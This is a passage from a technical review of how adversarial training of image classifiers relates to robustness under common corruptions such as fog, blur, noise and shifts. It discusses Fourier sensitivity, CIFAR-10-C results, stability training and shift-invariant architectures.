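Adversarial training prepares a network for alterations within a limit, which is usually small. For CIFAR-10, researchers often use an L-infinity limit of 8/255 (about 0.03) or an L2 limit between 0.1 and 1. Even a proof that no alteration within the limit can change the label would not cover alterations outside it.

Suppose a 32-by-32 colour picture has a dark left half, where every value is 0.1, and a bright right half, where every value is 0.9. Halving the contrast moves each value halfway to the average of 0.5, so 0.1 becomes 0.3 and 0.9 becomes 0.7. All 3,072 values change by 0.2, and the L2 norm of the change is

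$$\sqrt{3072\times 0.2^2}\approx 11.1.$$

The table compares this with three other alterations of the same picture. The haze moves each value 30% of the way to white.

| Alteration | L2 norm of the change | L-infinity norm of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast halved | 11.1 | 0.20 |
| Light haze | 10.6 | 0.27 |
| Shift by one pixel | 7.8 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.2 | 11.1 | about 0.7 |

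All four are far outside the usual limits. In this picture, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 covers only about the first 8% of a loss of contrast.

Adversarial training can still help with noise, because noise moves a picture only a short way towards the boundary. Suppose training moves a flat boundary from 0.2 to 0.8 away from the picture. The noise in the table moves the picture towards the boundary by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the flip probability falls from 16% to 0.003%. Halving the contrast, however, moves the picture in one fixed direction. If the component towards the boundary is only a tenth of the total length, it is still 1.1, so the picture crosses the boundary both before and after training. Shifts and rotations also move a picture in particular directions, and L-infinity training gave Engstrom and colleagues' networks no general protection against them.

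### Sensitivity at different frequencies

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) propose that frequency separates the corruptions adversarial training helps with from those it makes classifiers handle worse. Any picture is a sum of waves of light and dark, and the Fourier transform computes the strength of each wave. Wide, low-frequency waves make up broad patterns, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and narrow, high-frequency waves make up fine detail, such as fur.

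A Fourier heat map shows which waves cause a network to make errors. Yin and colleagues produce it as follows:

1. Take a single wave U with an L2 norm of 1. Two numbers, i and j, set its direction and spacing.
2. Add the wave to each test picture x, which gives x + rvU. The length v is the same for every wave, and the sign r is +1 or −1 at random. In colour pictures, alter each colour channel independently.
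3. Measure the share of altered pictures that the network labels wrongly, and use it to colour the cell (i, j) of a grid.
4. Repeat this for every wave, with the lowest frequencies at the centre of the grid.

Yin and colleagues added waves with an L2 norm of 4 to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network made far fewer errors at high frequencies but slightly more at the very lowest. In a second test, they filtered random noise to keep only a narrow band of the lowest frequencies and scaled it to a norm of 8. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors on this noise as the adversarially trained one.

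Subtracting the original picture from the corrupted one and taking the Fourier transform of the difference gives the frequencies of a corruption. Natural pictures consist mostly of low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it hides fine detail much more than broad patterns. Many kinds of blur mainly affect high frequencies because they remove fine detail. Fog and contrast loss mainly affect low frequencies. For contrast loss, this is because the difference is a fainter negative copy of the picture's own pattern, which is mostly low-frequency.

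Yin and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones. Fine detail is useful for classification. In one of their tests, ImageNet networks reached 50% accuracy from high-frequency detail that people can hardly see. A network that ignores such detail loses little accuracy when noise or blur damages that detail, but it has less other information to use when fog changes the broad patterns.

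### Accuracy and flip rates on CIFAR-10-C

CIFAR-10-C applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to CIFAR-10 images. The table shows some of Yin and colleagues' results, averaged over the five severity levels. They measured accuracy, but the limits derived earlier also give a range of possible flip rates for each network.

| Corruption | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarially trained | Possible flip rate, ordinary | Possible flip rate, adversarially trained |
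|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 87.3% | – | – |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 28.5–36.0% | 4.5–30.0% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 39.5–47.0% | 7.1–32.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 23.5–31.0% | 5.1–30.6% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.6% | 11.7–19.2% | 3.7–29.2% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 14.0–21.5% | 10.3–35.8% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 6.3–13.8% | 14.6–40.1% |

The two ranges do not overlap under fog or glass blur, so the adversarially trained network must have changed more labels than the other network under fog and fewer under glass blur. For the other corruptions in the table, the accuracies do not determine which network has the higher flip rate.

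Contrast is a less clear case than fog. The adversarially trained network is less accurate than the ordinary one at reduced contrast, but it is also less accurate on unaltered pictures. Reducing contrast lowers its accuracy by 10.3 points, compared with 14.0 for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues reported a much larger difference at the highest severity, where the ordinary network was right 85.7% of the time and the adversarially trained one 55.3%. Yin and colleagues averaged over five severities, which can hide a large drop at the highest one. But Ford and colleagues' ordinary network did better at the highest severity than Yin and colleagues' did on average, so the two tests must have differed in the networks or in how they produced the corruption.

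Adversarial training improved one of the benchmark's scores and worsened the other. Average accuracy under the corruptions rose from 77.3% to 81.0%, but mean corruption error also rose, from 100 to 108. Mean corruption error divides a network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error before averaging, so it gives more weight to new errors on corruptions that the ordinary network handled well. The error in fog rose from 10.0% to 27.4%, a factor of 2.7. The error in impulse noise fell by almost as many points, from 45.7% to 31.2%, but this is a factor of only 0.7.

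### Testing the frequency explanation

If reliance on low frequencies causes these results, removing high frequencies without adversarial training should have similar effects. Yin and colleagues trained a network with a low-pass filter in front of it. Accuracy under glass blur rose from 56.8% to 87.7%, while accuracy fell from 90.0% to 81.9% in fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% at reduced contrast. On ImageNet, they also tried a filter that removed the lowest frequencies, which raised accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and lowered it under glass blur from 41.9% to 34.6%.

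Adversarial training also changed the frequencies of successful attacks. Attacks on the ordinary network were spread evenly over all frequencies, while those on the adversarially trained network consisted mostly of low frequencies, as natural pictures do. But the ordinary network was still sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. Yin and colleagues therefore expect a search among low-frequency alterations to find errors easily. This is one reason why JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, is a poor defence against attacks.

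One experiment by Yin and colleagues does not fit a simple division into high and low frequencies. They generated random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves but less accurate in fog, where its accuracy at the highest severity fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, which contain most of a natural image. The waves in the random noise were also unrelated to one another, so the noise could match the strength of fog without looking like it. Frequency therefore helps explain the effect of adversarial training but is not enough to predict the effect of training on a given alteration.

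Later papers have adopted the main finding. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) credits it to Yin and colleagues and to Tsuzuku and Sato, who also tested networks with individual waves. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that robustness to fog, haze and contrast is harder to achieve than robustness to high-frequency corruptions. An experiment that varied the strength of adversarial training confirmed the problem with fog and contrast but contradicted the idea that adversarial training helps little with corruptions overall.

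### Training with smaller limits

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that earlier studies mostly used existing networks without adjusting the limit on perturbation size in adversarial training. They trained ResNet-18 networks with different L-infinity limits and measured average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which was 74.5% with ordinary training, 82.7% with a limit of 1/255, and 73.8% with the usual limit of 8/255. With the 1/255 limit, accuracy on unaltered images fell only slightly, from 95.1% to 93.3%.

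More adversarial robustness does not always mean better performance under corruptions. A wider limit makes the network resist larger attacks, but it also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, and beyond some point this loss outweighs the gain. A tester who chose the network most resistant to large attacks would miss the one that performs best on CIFAR-10-C. The point at which the gain disappears varies. Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network improved on the benchmark overall, and Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to its architecture and training settings.

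Adversarial training with an L2 limit of only 0.1 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 83.4%, although the corruptions have L2 norms about ten times that limit. Kireev and colleagues suggest that moving the nearest part of the decision boundary farther away also increases the boundary's average distance, as Ford and colleagues had argued for noise. They also compared adversarial training with training on Gaussian noise of a fixed strength. A network trained only on images with noise of σ = 0.05 had its lowest loss close to that noise level and a higher loss under weaker noise. In high dimensions, nearly all noise of a given strength has about the same L2 norm, so this training does little to control the loss at smaller distances. Adversarial training covers every perturbation up to its limit and did not have this problem.

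In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell in fog and at reduced contrast, even though the average for each of the four groups of corruptions rose. On ImageNet-100, a version of ImageNet with 100 labels, average accuracy under corruptions rose only from 47.5% to 48.4%. They chose the training limits using results on the test corruptions, which could exaggerate the gains, but choosing them on separate corruptions led to the same results.

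They then limited how different the altered picture could look from the original, as measured by the outputs of a neural network's layers. Searching for the worst picture within this limit takes a lot of computation, so they altered the layers' outputs directly during training. This raised accuracy to 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on ImageNet-100. Both are small improvements over the L2 limit, so the choice of norm explains only part of why adversarially trained classifiers still fail on corruptions.

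### The claim of independence

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish in ImageNet pictures, with 10,000 pictures per class, and report that ResNet-50 led to the same conclusions. They trained one network normally and four adversarially, each with a different attack: the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, and a version of each that targets the label with the lowest predicted probability. The size of each attack varied at random between 0.005 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

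Laugros and colleagues chose ten common alterations for the comparison. They left out JPEG compression because it hardly affected the ordinary network. They included only one kind of noise and one kind of blur, because training on any kind of noise helped with the other kinds, and likewise for blur. One of the ten, a vertical flip, has no intensity. The other nine ranged in intensity from the point where the ordinary network's accuracy began to fall to the point where the alteration became visually disturbing to people.

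Their robustness score for an alteration φ is

$$R^{\varphi}=\frac{A_\varphi}{A_{\text{clean}}},$$

where A_φ is accuracy on altered pictures and A_clean is accuracy on unaltered ones. The ordinary network has a clean accuracy of 83% and a score of 0.81 in Gaussian noise, so it labels about 67% of the noisy pictures correctly. The table compares it with the network trained against projected gradient descent.

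| Alteration | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 | +0.14 |
| Periodic artefacts | 0.81 | 0.88 | +0.07 |
| Obstruction | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 | +0.16 |
| Contrast loss | 0.87 | 0.75 | −0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 | −0.07 |
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Shift | 0.89 | 0.81 | −0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 | −0.03 |
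| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 | +0.01 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

Laugros and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the score under white-box projected gradient descent from 0.00 to 0.42, but the mean score on common alterations stayed at 0.85. A network trained on all ten common alterations had a mean score of 0.97 on them but scored only 0.01 under the same attack. They conclude that neither kind of robustness helps with the other.

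Adversarial training predicts a large gain in robustness under noise and blur and a loss at reduced contrast, and the other three adversarially trained networks show the same pattern. The gains and losses happen to cancel over these ten alterations, so the equal means do not show that adversarial robustness is independent of robustness to common alterations.

The mean depends on which corruptions are included. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur. If Laugros and colleagues had counted noise three times and blur four times, the mean would have been 0.83 for the ordinary network and 0.88 for the adversarially trained one. Without noise and blur, the means would have been 0.86 and 0.83. The data support only the narrower conclusion that adversarial training did not improve average robustness on this set of corruptions.

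Dividing by clean accuracy can also change which network ranks as more robust. By this score, Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network is more robust to contrast loss than their ordinary one (0.88 against 0.85), although it labels fewer low-contrast pictures correctly. Laugros and colleagues' networks became less robust to reduced contrast even by this score, so low clean accuracy does not explain their result.

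### Steadier probabilities

*The Analysis of the Expected Change in the Classification Probability* provides evidence in favour of adversarial training. It finds that the expected change in the predicted label's probability under small random alterations is lower for adversarially trained networks. This is consistent with their better accuracy in noise, but a network can also lower this expected change by being less confident.

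For example, if noise reverses a 1-point lead of "cat" over "dog" in a network with two labels, the probability of "cat" falls from 0.73 to 0.27. In a network that computes the same scores divided by four, the probability falls only from 0.56 to 0.44, although the predicted label changes in both. Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training with a small perturbation limit brought CIFAR-10 networks' confidence on corrupted images closer to their accuracy, so a change in confidence is plausibly part of the explanation.

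Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, compared predictions over the frames of real videos. They treated a network's outputs for successive frames as points on a path and measured how sharply the path bends. If xₜ is the list of outputs for frame t and vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁ is the change since the previous frame, the curvature is

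$$c_t=\arccos\left(\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert}\right),$$

the angle between one change and the next. It is zero if the outputs keep moving in the same direction and 180 degrees if they move back the way they came.

Adversarially trained image classifiers had straighter paths than ordinary ones. Among adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, those with straighter paths also tended to be more accurate under attack. Harrington and colleagues then compared an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an ordinary one on videos from the VGGSound dataset. The probability of the true label varied less from frame to frame in the adversarially trained network.

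This suggests that adversarial training can steady predictions under natural movement, but the comparison involves only two networks and does not count changed labels. For example, a network that gives the true label a probability of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in four frames never changes its label, although the standard deviation is 0.13. A network that gives it 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05 has a standard deviation of only 0.025 but may switch between wrong labels in every frame. Harrington and colleagues also found that networks designed for robustness to corruptions or shifts did not straighten videos in the same way, so a straight path is not a general sign of stability.

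### Reliance on backgrounds

Training a network to resist attacks can make it rely more on features that happen to accompany an object. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) call these features spurious, and call the features that determine the label core. For example, water behind a duck is a spurious feature because the correct label would still be "duck" if the bird were on grass.

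They explain the effect with a linear model that predicts a number Y from a list of features X by giving each feature a weight. If θ is the list of weights, the largest squared error an attacker can cause within a limit ε is

$$\big(\lvert Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle\rvert+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2,$$

where ⟨X, θ⟩ is the weighted sum of the features. For an attack with an L2 limit, ‖θ‖_q is the L2 norm of the weights. For one with an L-infinity limit, it is their L1 norm, the sum of their sizes. Adversarial training therefore favours weights with a small norm as well as accurate predictions.

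Suppose the background feature always equals the core feature in the training data. A model can put all its weight on the core feature, with weights (1, 0), or split it equally, with weights (½, ½). Both models predict equally well on the training data. An L2 attack of size ε can move the first model's prediction by ε but the second's by only 0.71ε, because the attacker must split the change between two features. Adversarial training therefore favors the second model, which uses the background. If the background is later absent and its feature drops to zero, this model's prediction is half what it should be.

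An L-infinity attacker can change both features by the full limit ε, so splitting the weight between them brings no advantage. But if the background feature is always twice as large as the core feature, the model can use the background alone with a weight of ½, and the attack then moves its prediction by only ½ε. L-infinity training therefore encourages reliance on a spurious feature if that feature varies more than the core one.

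Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained networks on five image datasets for measuring how much a network relies on backgrounds or other context. One of these, ObjectNet, shows household objects from unusual viewpoints. The adversarially trained networks relied more on backgrounds than ordinary networks did, and L2 training had a larger effect than L-infinity training, which is consistent with the linear model. Moayeri and colleagues also found that spurious features can improve adversarial robustness as long as the test images have the same backgrounds as the training images. A network's high accuracy under attack may therefore depend on a feature that is no longer in view when the camera moves.

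These tests concern natural changes of scene, so they do not measure stability under simulated corruptions. But the linear model may also explain why adversarially trained classifiers rely on low frequencies. An attacker who can change each value by 0.1 can erase stripes that alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, but can only reduce the difference between regions at 0.1 and 0.9 from 0.8 to 0.6. Training against this attacker favours the broad pattern because it is harder to erase. Natural pictures vary most at low frequencies, which are also the frequencies that fog and contrast loss change most.

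### Vision-language models and vision transformers

Recent tests of CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, also find that resistance to attacks does not carry over to all other changes. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, compared four standard CLIP models with six "robust CLIP" models, which had further training on adversarially altered pictures. The two groups were about equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The harder tests included:

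- RTA-100, which has 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words attached, such as a sticker with the name of another object
- ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 networks misclassify but people mostly recognize
- generated pictures of animals, for which the researchers searched for descriptions that led to classification errors, often with unusual details such as a dog stretching on a foggy day

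The robust models did worse than the standard ones in most cases. Their accuracy was 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, both below standard CLIP. Visualisations showed that the robust models' attention was smoother, but misleading text still affected the models. Since the robust and standard models had similar accuracy on ordinary pictures, a general loss of accuracy is unlikely to explain these results.

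None of these tests applies a corruption at increasing intensity, so they provide no prediction-change curve. Two of the three also use pictures chosen because some classifier got them wrong, so the pictures are harder than a random sample of natural ones. The audit still shows that, even for models trained on very large collections of web images, resistance to small pixel changes can come with more errors on other kinds of difficult pictures. SigLIP2, a related model without this adversarial fine-tuning, did best overall.

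In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) continued training a vision transformer on pictures with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise, and called this "adversarial fine-tuning". They did not search for alterations that raise the model's loss, so their results concern training on corruptions, not adversarial training as defined here. Fine-tuning on strong blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%, but hardly changed accuracy on noisy pictures. Fine-tuning on noise had little effect on accuracy on blurred pictures, and neither kind made much difference on unaltered pictures. With 1,000 test pictures, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.4 points, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from one corruption to the other.

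Gao and colleagues call blur a low-frequency corruption, presumably because it preserves low frequencies. Yin and colleagues classify corruptions by the frequencies they change, which makes Gaussian blur a high-frequency corruption, like noise. On that classification, a network that had only learned to ignore fine detail should have improved on both blur and noise. The lack of transfer between them suggests that fine-tuning taught the transformer something more specific to each corruption. Gao and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned networks reached the right label in earlier layers, while the features they extracted from original and corrupted pictures were about as similar as before.

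## What training for stability does to adversarial robustness

A developer can lower a classifier's flip rate by training it on transformed pictures, penalising any change in its output when a picture is transformed, or choosing an architecture that computes the same scores before and after the transformation. The effect of these stability methods on adversarial robustness ranges from a moderate gain to a large loss, and several of the papers that recommend them include no test of it.

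If the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance m from an input, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ flips the prediction with probability Φ(−m/σ), so training that lowers this flip rate must also move the boundary away from the input. But the added distance may be too small to stop an attacker. If training cuts the flip rate at σ = 0.1 from 16% to 2.3%, m rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and an attacker with an L2 limit of 0.5 can still cross the boundary.

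### Training on noisy and blurred pictures

Data augmentation with noise needs surprisingly few noisy pictures. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and varied the share of corrupted training pictures from 0% to 100%. They used Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, and salt-and-pepper noise (which turns random pixels black or white), each at three intensities, and repeated every training run ten times.

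Without corrupted images in the training data, accuracy was about 25% under the strongest salt-and-pepper noise and 20% under the strongest blur. When 10% to 20% of the training images had the same corruption, accuracy rose to about 91% under the noise and above 80% under the blur. Larger shares improved accuracy little further. Training with the noise lowered accuracy on unaltered images only to about 91%, but training with strong blur lowered it much further.

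These accuracies also show that the network became more stable. Under the strongest salt-and-pepper noise, the flip rate must have been at least 67% before the change in training and at most about 18% after it. However, each test used the same corruption and intensity as training, so the results give little evidence about other corruptions. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues also tested no adversarial attacks.

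Training on blur can have wider effects. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained eight convolutional architectures on a mixture of clear and blurred pictures. The networks relied more on low frequencies and object shapes, and became more accurate under most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, including noise. Gao and colleagues found almost no transfer from blur to noise, but they fine-tuned a transformer, whereas Jang and Tong trained convolutional networks, some on blur up to 8 pixels wide.

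#### Alternating clean and noisy training

In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) train a network for one pass on a noisy copy of the training set after every five passes on the clean set. They use smaller weight updates during the noisy pass. The table shows errors for a WideResNet on CIFAR-100. AugMix, an existing method, mixes several transformed versions of each picture.

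| Training | Error on unaltered pictures | Error under corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 25.7% | 52.6% |
| Interleaved Gaussian noise | 24.9% | 47.5% |
| Interleaved impulse noise | 24.8% | 49.3% |
| AugMix | 25.2% | 36.9% |
| AugMix and interleaved impulse noise | 24.3% | 36.5% |

Wiemann and colleagues tested interleaving on corrupted images and on unusual renderings of objects, such as drawings, but not against adversarial attacks. Interleaving improved accuracy on both kinds of images with almost no extra computation, though AugMix helped far more on corrupted images. On ImageNet, interleaved Gaussian noise lowered a vision transformer's error on corrupted images from 69.5% to 66.1%.

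Their analysis of the loss nevertheless helps explain why training on noise may do little against attacks. For weak Gaussian noise, the average loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}(x+\sigma z)\big]\approx \text{loss}(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial^2\,\text{loss}}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The added term measures how sharply the loss curves. It doesn't include the slope of the loss, because noise is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. An attacker always changes the picture to raise the loss, so a steep slope helps the attacker even if it doesn't affect the average loss under noise. The curvature term can still reduce the slope indirectly, mainly for pictures the classifier is unsure about.

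Impulse noise does leave a slope term, because it pulls each pixel towards the middle of the range on average. If p is the probability that the noise replaces a pixel, the term is

$$p\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\tfrac12-x_i\Big)\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial x_i}.$$

Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a penalty on sensitivity to the input, but positive and negative slopes can cancel. If two pixels both have the value 0.2, and the loss has a slope of 10 in the first and −10 in the second, the term is p × (0.3 × 10 − 0.3 × 10) = 0. An attacker can still increase the loss by 0.2 by raising the first pixel by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01.

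### Penalising a change in the output

Augmentation can also harm performance on the original task. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, found this with a network that ranks pictures by similarity. Its score, correct rankings minus incorrect ones, fell from 7,312 to 5,065 when they trained it on pictures with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.2.

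They therefore used the noisy copy x′ only to check whether the output changed. Their method, stability training, minimises

$$L(x,x')=L_0(x)+\alpha\,L_{\text{stability}}(x,x'),$$

where L₀ is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture and α sets the weight of the stability loss. For a classifier, the stability loss is

$$L_{\text{stability}}(x,x')=-\sum_j P(y_j\mid x)\,\log P(y_j\mid x'),$$

where P(yⱼ | x) is the probability that the network gives to label j. Suppose the network gives "cat" and "dog" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the original, and 0.6 and 0.4 on the noisy copy. The stability loss is −0.9 ln 0.6 − 0.1 ln 0.4 = 0.55. If the noisy copy also had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss would be 0.33.

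Like the flip rate, the stability loss does not use the true label, so L₀ has to keep the predictions accurate. The loss is above zero even when the two outputs agree, unless the network is completely certain, so training can also lower it by making the network more confident. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, remove this effect by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

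$$D_{\text{KL}}=\sum_j P(y_j\mid x)\,\log\frac{P(y_j\mid x)}{P(y_j\mid x')},$$

which is 0.23 in the example and zero whenever the outputs agree.

Zheng and colleagues trained an Inception network for ImageNet with Gaussian noise and tested it on compressed images. At JPEG quality 10, stability training raised accuracy from 61.1% to 67.9%, so the benefit of training with noise extended to a different kind of damage. Accuracy on the original images was 77.8% before and 77.9% after, a difference within the sampling error. Adversarial examples partly motivated the work, but the experiments included no attacks.

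#### A test with a simple attack

Laermann and colleagues compared stability training with augmentation on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Augmentation could be better at the exact noise level used in training, but stability training worked over a wider range of noise levels and depended less on settings. Augmentation sometimes made a network worse on other corruptions. For example, after training on pictures that had been shrunk and enlarged again, even the best augmented network was nearly 10% less accurate on JPEG pictures than the original network.

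They also attacked their ResNet-18 networks with the fast gradient sign method. Stability training that used adversarial examples as the altered copies made the network more accurate than the baseline at every attack strength, but adversarial training did better against attacks of medium strength. Both methods search for harmful alterations during training, so we can learn little about random transformations from comparing them. Stability training with ordinary Gaussian noise is more relevant, and it also improved accuracy under attack.

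Laermann and colleagues warn that success against this attack is a limited indicator of adversarial robustness. Its single step can miss nearby errors. Suppose a classifier errs when an attacker changes every value by between 0.02 and 0.05 in the gradient's direction, but is correct at 0.1. A single step of 0.1 misses these errors, while projected gradient descent with steps of 0.01 can find them. Training can also change the loss so that the gradient at the original picture points in a poor direction for the attack, which would make the classifier harder to attack in one step without moving its nearest error farther away.

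### Noise inside the network

A recent experiment shows how much the choice of attack matters. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, add random noise to the outputs of a layer inside the network, both in training and when it makes predictions. They shape the noise to resemble the effect of a chosen alteration:

1. Train an ordinary network.
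2. Run it on original and altered pictures, and record how the outputs of one layer differ.
3. Compute the covariance of these differences, which shows how strongly each output varies and which outputs vary together.
4. Add Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer, freeze the weights up to that point, and retrain the later layers on unaltered pictures.

The main network has three convolutional and three fully connected layers, and classifies Fashion-MNIST clothing images. The table gives its accuracy under attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.16, averaged over ten training runs. "Independent noise" has the same strength in every output and no correlations. AutoPGD is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, and the Square attack tries random changes to square patches without using gradients.

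| Attack | No noise | Independent noise | Structured noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 16% | 35% | 50% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0% | 9% | 35% |
| AutoPGD | 0% | 4% | 33% |
| Square | 6% | 59% | 75% |

Independent noise protects a third of the pictures against the fast gradient method but only one in 25 against AutoPGD, so testing with the first attack alone would overstate its protection. Structured noise keeps part of its benefit against AutoPGD, the stronger attack. However, its covariance in these tests came from attacks of the same type and strength as those it was tested against, which a defender would not normally know in advance. Covariances from one gradient-based attack did work about equally well against the others.

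Even 33% may be too high, because Preble and colleagues do not describe averaging the gradient over many draws of the noise. A well-adapted attack does this when a network's output is random, since the gradient from one draw can point in a poor direction. They also found adversarial training more effective than structured noise, with 74% accuracy compared with 57% under projected gradient descent with a limit of 0.1.

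Noise based on rotations raised accuracy on rotated pictures from 28% to 63%, and noise based on motion blur raised accuracy on motion-blurred pictures from 30% to 64%. But noise based on most transformations of this kind gave little or no protection against attacks. The exception was noise based on the effect of Gaussian noise on the input, which protected against attacks about as well as noise based on the attacks themselves.

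### Building in shift invariance

An architecture that ignores shifts can have a flip rate of exactly zero under them and be easier to attack for that reason. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrate this with just two pictures, one of a white dot on a grey background and one of a black dot in the same place. Count grey as 0, white as 1 and black as −1, and let a linear classifier answer "white" if

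$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_nx_n>0.$$

If the dot never moves, the classifier can put all its weight on that one pixel. The boundary is then a distance m = 1 from each picture, so an attacker has to turn the dot grey.

Now require the classifier to be right wherever the dot is, with shifts that wrap around the edges. A white dot at position i has a score of wᵢ, and its distance from the boundary is wᵢ/‖w‖₂. Raising the weight of one pixel makes a dot there safer but brings dots elsewhere closer to the boundary. The smallest distance is therefore greatest when all the weights are equal, which gives

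$$m=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

The classifier now adds up the pixels. In a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, m is 1/28, or about 0.036. An attacker can bring the sum to zero by lowering every pixel by 1/784, about a sixth of one step in an 8-bit image, and the white dot still looks white.

Singla and colleagues prove in general that a shift-invariant linear classifier can separate two classes only by their total brightness. The gap between the classes, which they call the margin, is the smallest difference between their pixel sums, divided by √n. In the example it is 2/√n, twice the distance m from either picture to the boundary.

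The invariant classifier is also much less stable under noise. At σ = 0.1, independent noise changes its label with probability Φ(−0.036/0.1), or 36%, but almost never changes the label of the classifier that uses one pixel. Stability under shifts can therefore conflict with stability under noise, even without an attack.

#### From the linear classifier to neural networks

Singla and colleagues extend the argument to two-layer networks without constant terms, using a theory of infinitely wide networks. A fully connected network trained on the two dot pictures has the same boundary as the classifier that uses the dot, while a convolutional network with global average pooling has the same boundary as the one that adds up the pixels. Networks of ordinary width behaved as predicted. The smallest successful attacks had a length of about 1 on the fully connected network and about 1/√n on the convolutional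 one.

Shift invariance alone does not require such a small distance. A classifier could add the brightest and darkest pixel values and answer "white" if the total is above zero. Its answer does not depend on where the dot is. To change the answer, an attacker has to reduce the white dot to 0.5 and darken another pixel to −0.5, a change of length √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71 for a picture of any size. The distance drops to 1/√n because the trained network effectively averages over the whole picture.

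### Shift-invariant networks under attack

Singla and colleagues tested the effect on real images by attacking networks with ten-step projected gradient descent, limiting the size of the perturbation in the L2 and L-infinity norms. On handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, fully connected networks were about as accurate as shift-invariant convolutional networks on the original images but more accurate under attack, especially when large perturbations were allowed.

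Their best-controlled experiment varied the shift invariance of a single network design. Each network had one convolutional layer with 1,000 filters, all 28 pixels wide, the full width of a digit picture. Without padding, a filter fits in only one position, so the layer is fully connected. Padding that wraps the picture around its edges lets the filter slide. As the padding grew from 0 to 28 pixels, consistency under random shifts rose from 18% to 98%, and accuracy under attack fell. The networks differed only in their padding, so this is good evidence that the built-in invariance caused the drop in accuracy under attack, at least for small networks and digits.

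In comparisons between larger networks, those less consistent under shifts again withstood attacks better, but this has more possible explanations because the networks also differ in depth, training and many other respects. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet had a consistency of 35%, while the ResNets were above 75%. AlexNet was less accurate on unaltered pictures but lost accuracy more slowly as the attack grew stronger. On ImageNet, two vision transformers had consistencies of 84% and 78%, compared with 87% and 88% for two convolutional networks, and the transformers withstood attacks better. Singla and colleagues checked one alternative explanation, batch normalisation, and found that AlexNet was also more robust than VGG networks that didn't use it.

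### When invariance costs robustness

Training for invariance to rotation can also reduce adversarial robustness. According to Singla and colleagues, Kamath and colleagues (2020) used augmentation to make two types of network more invariant to rotation: ordinary convolutional networks and networks whose layers treat rotated patterns alike. Adversarial robustness decreased in both types.

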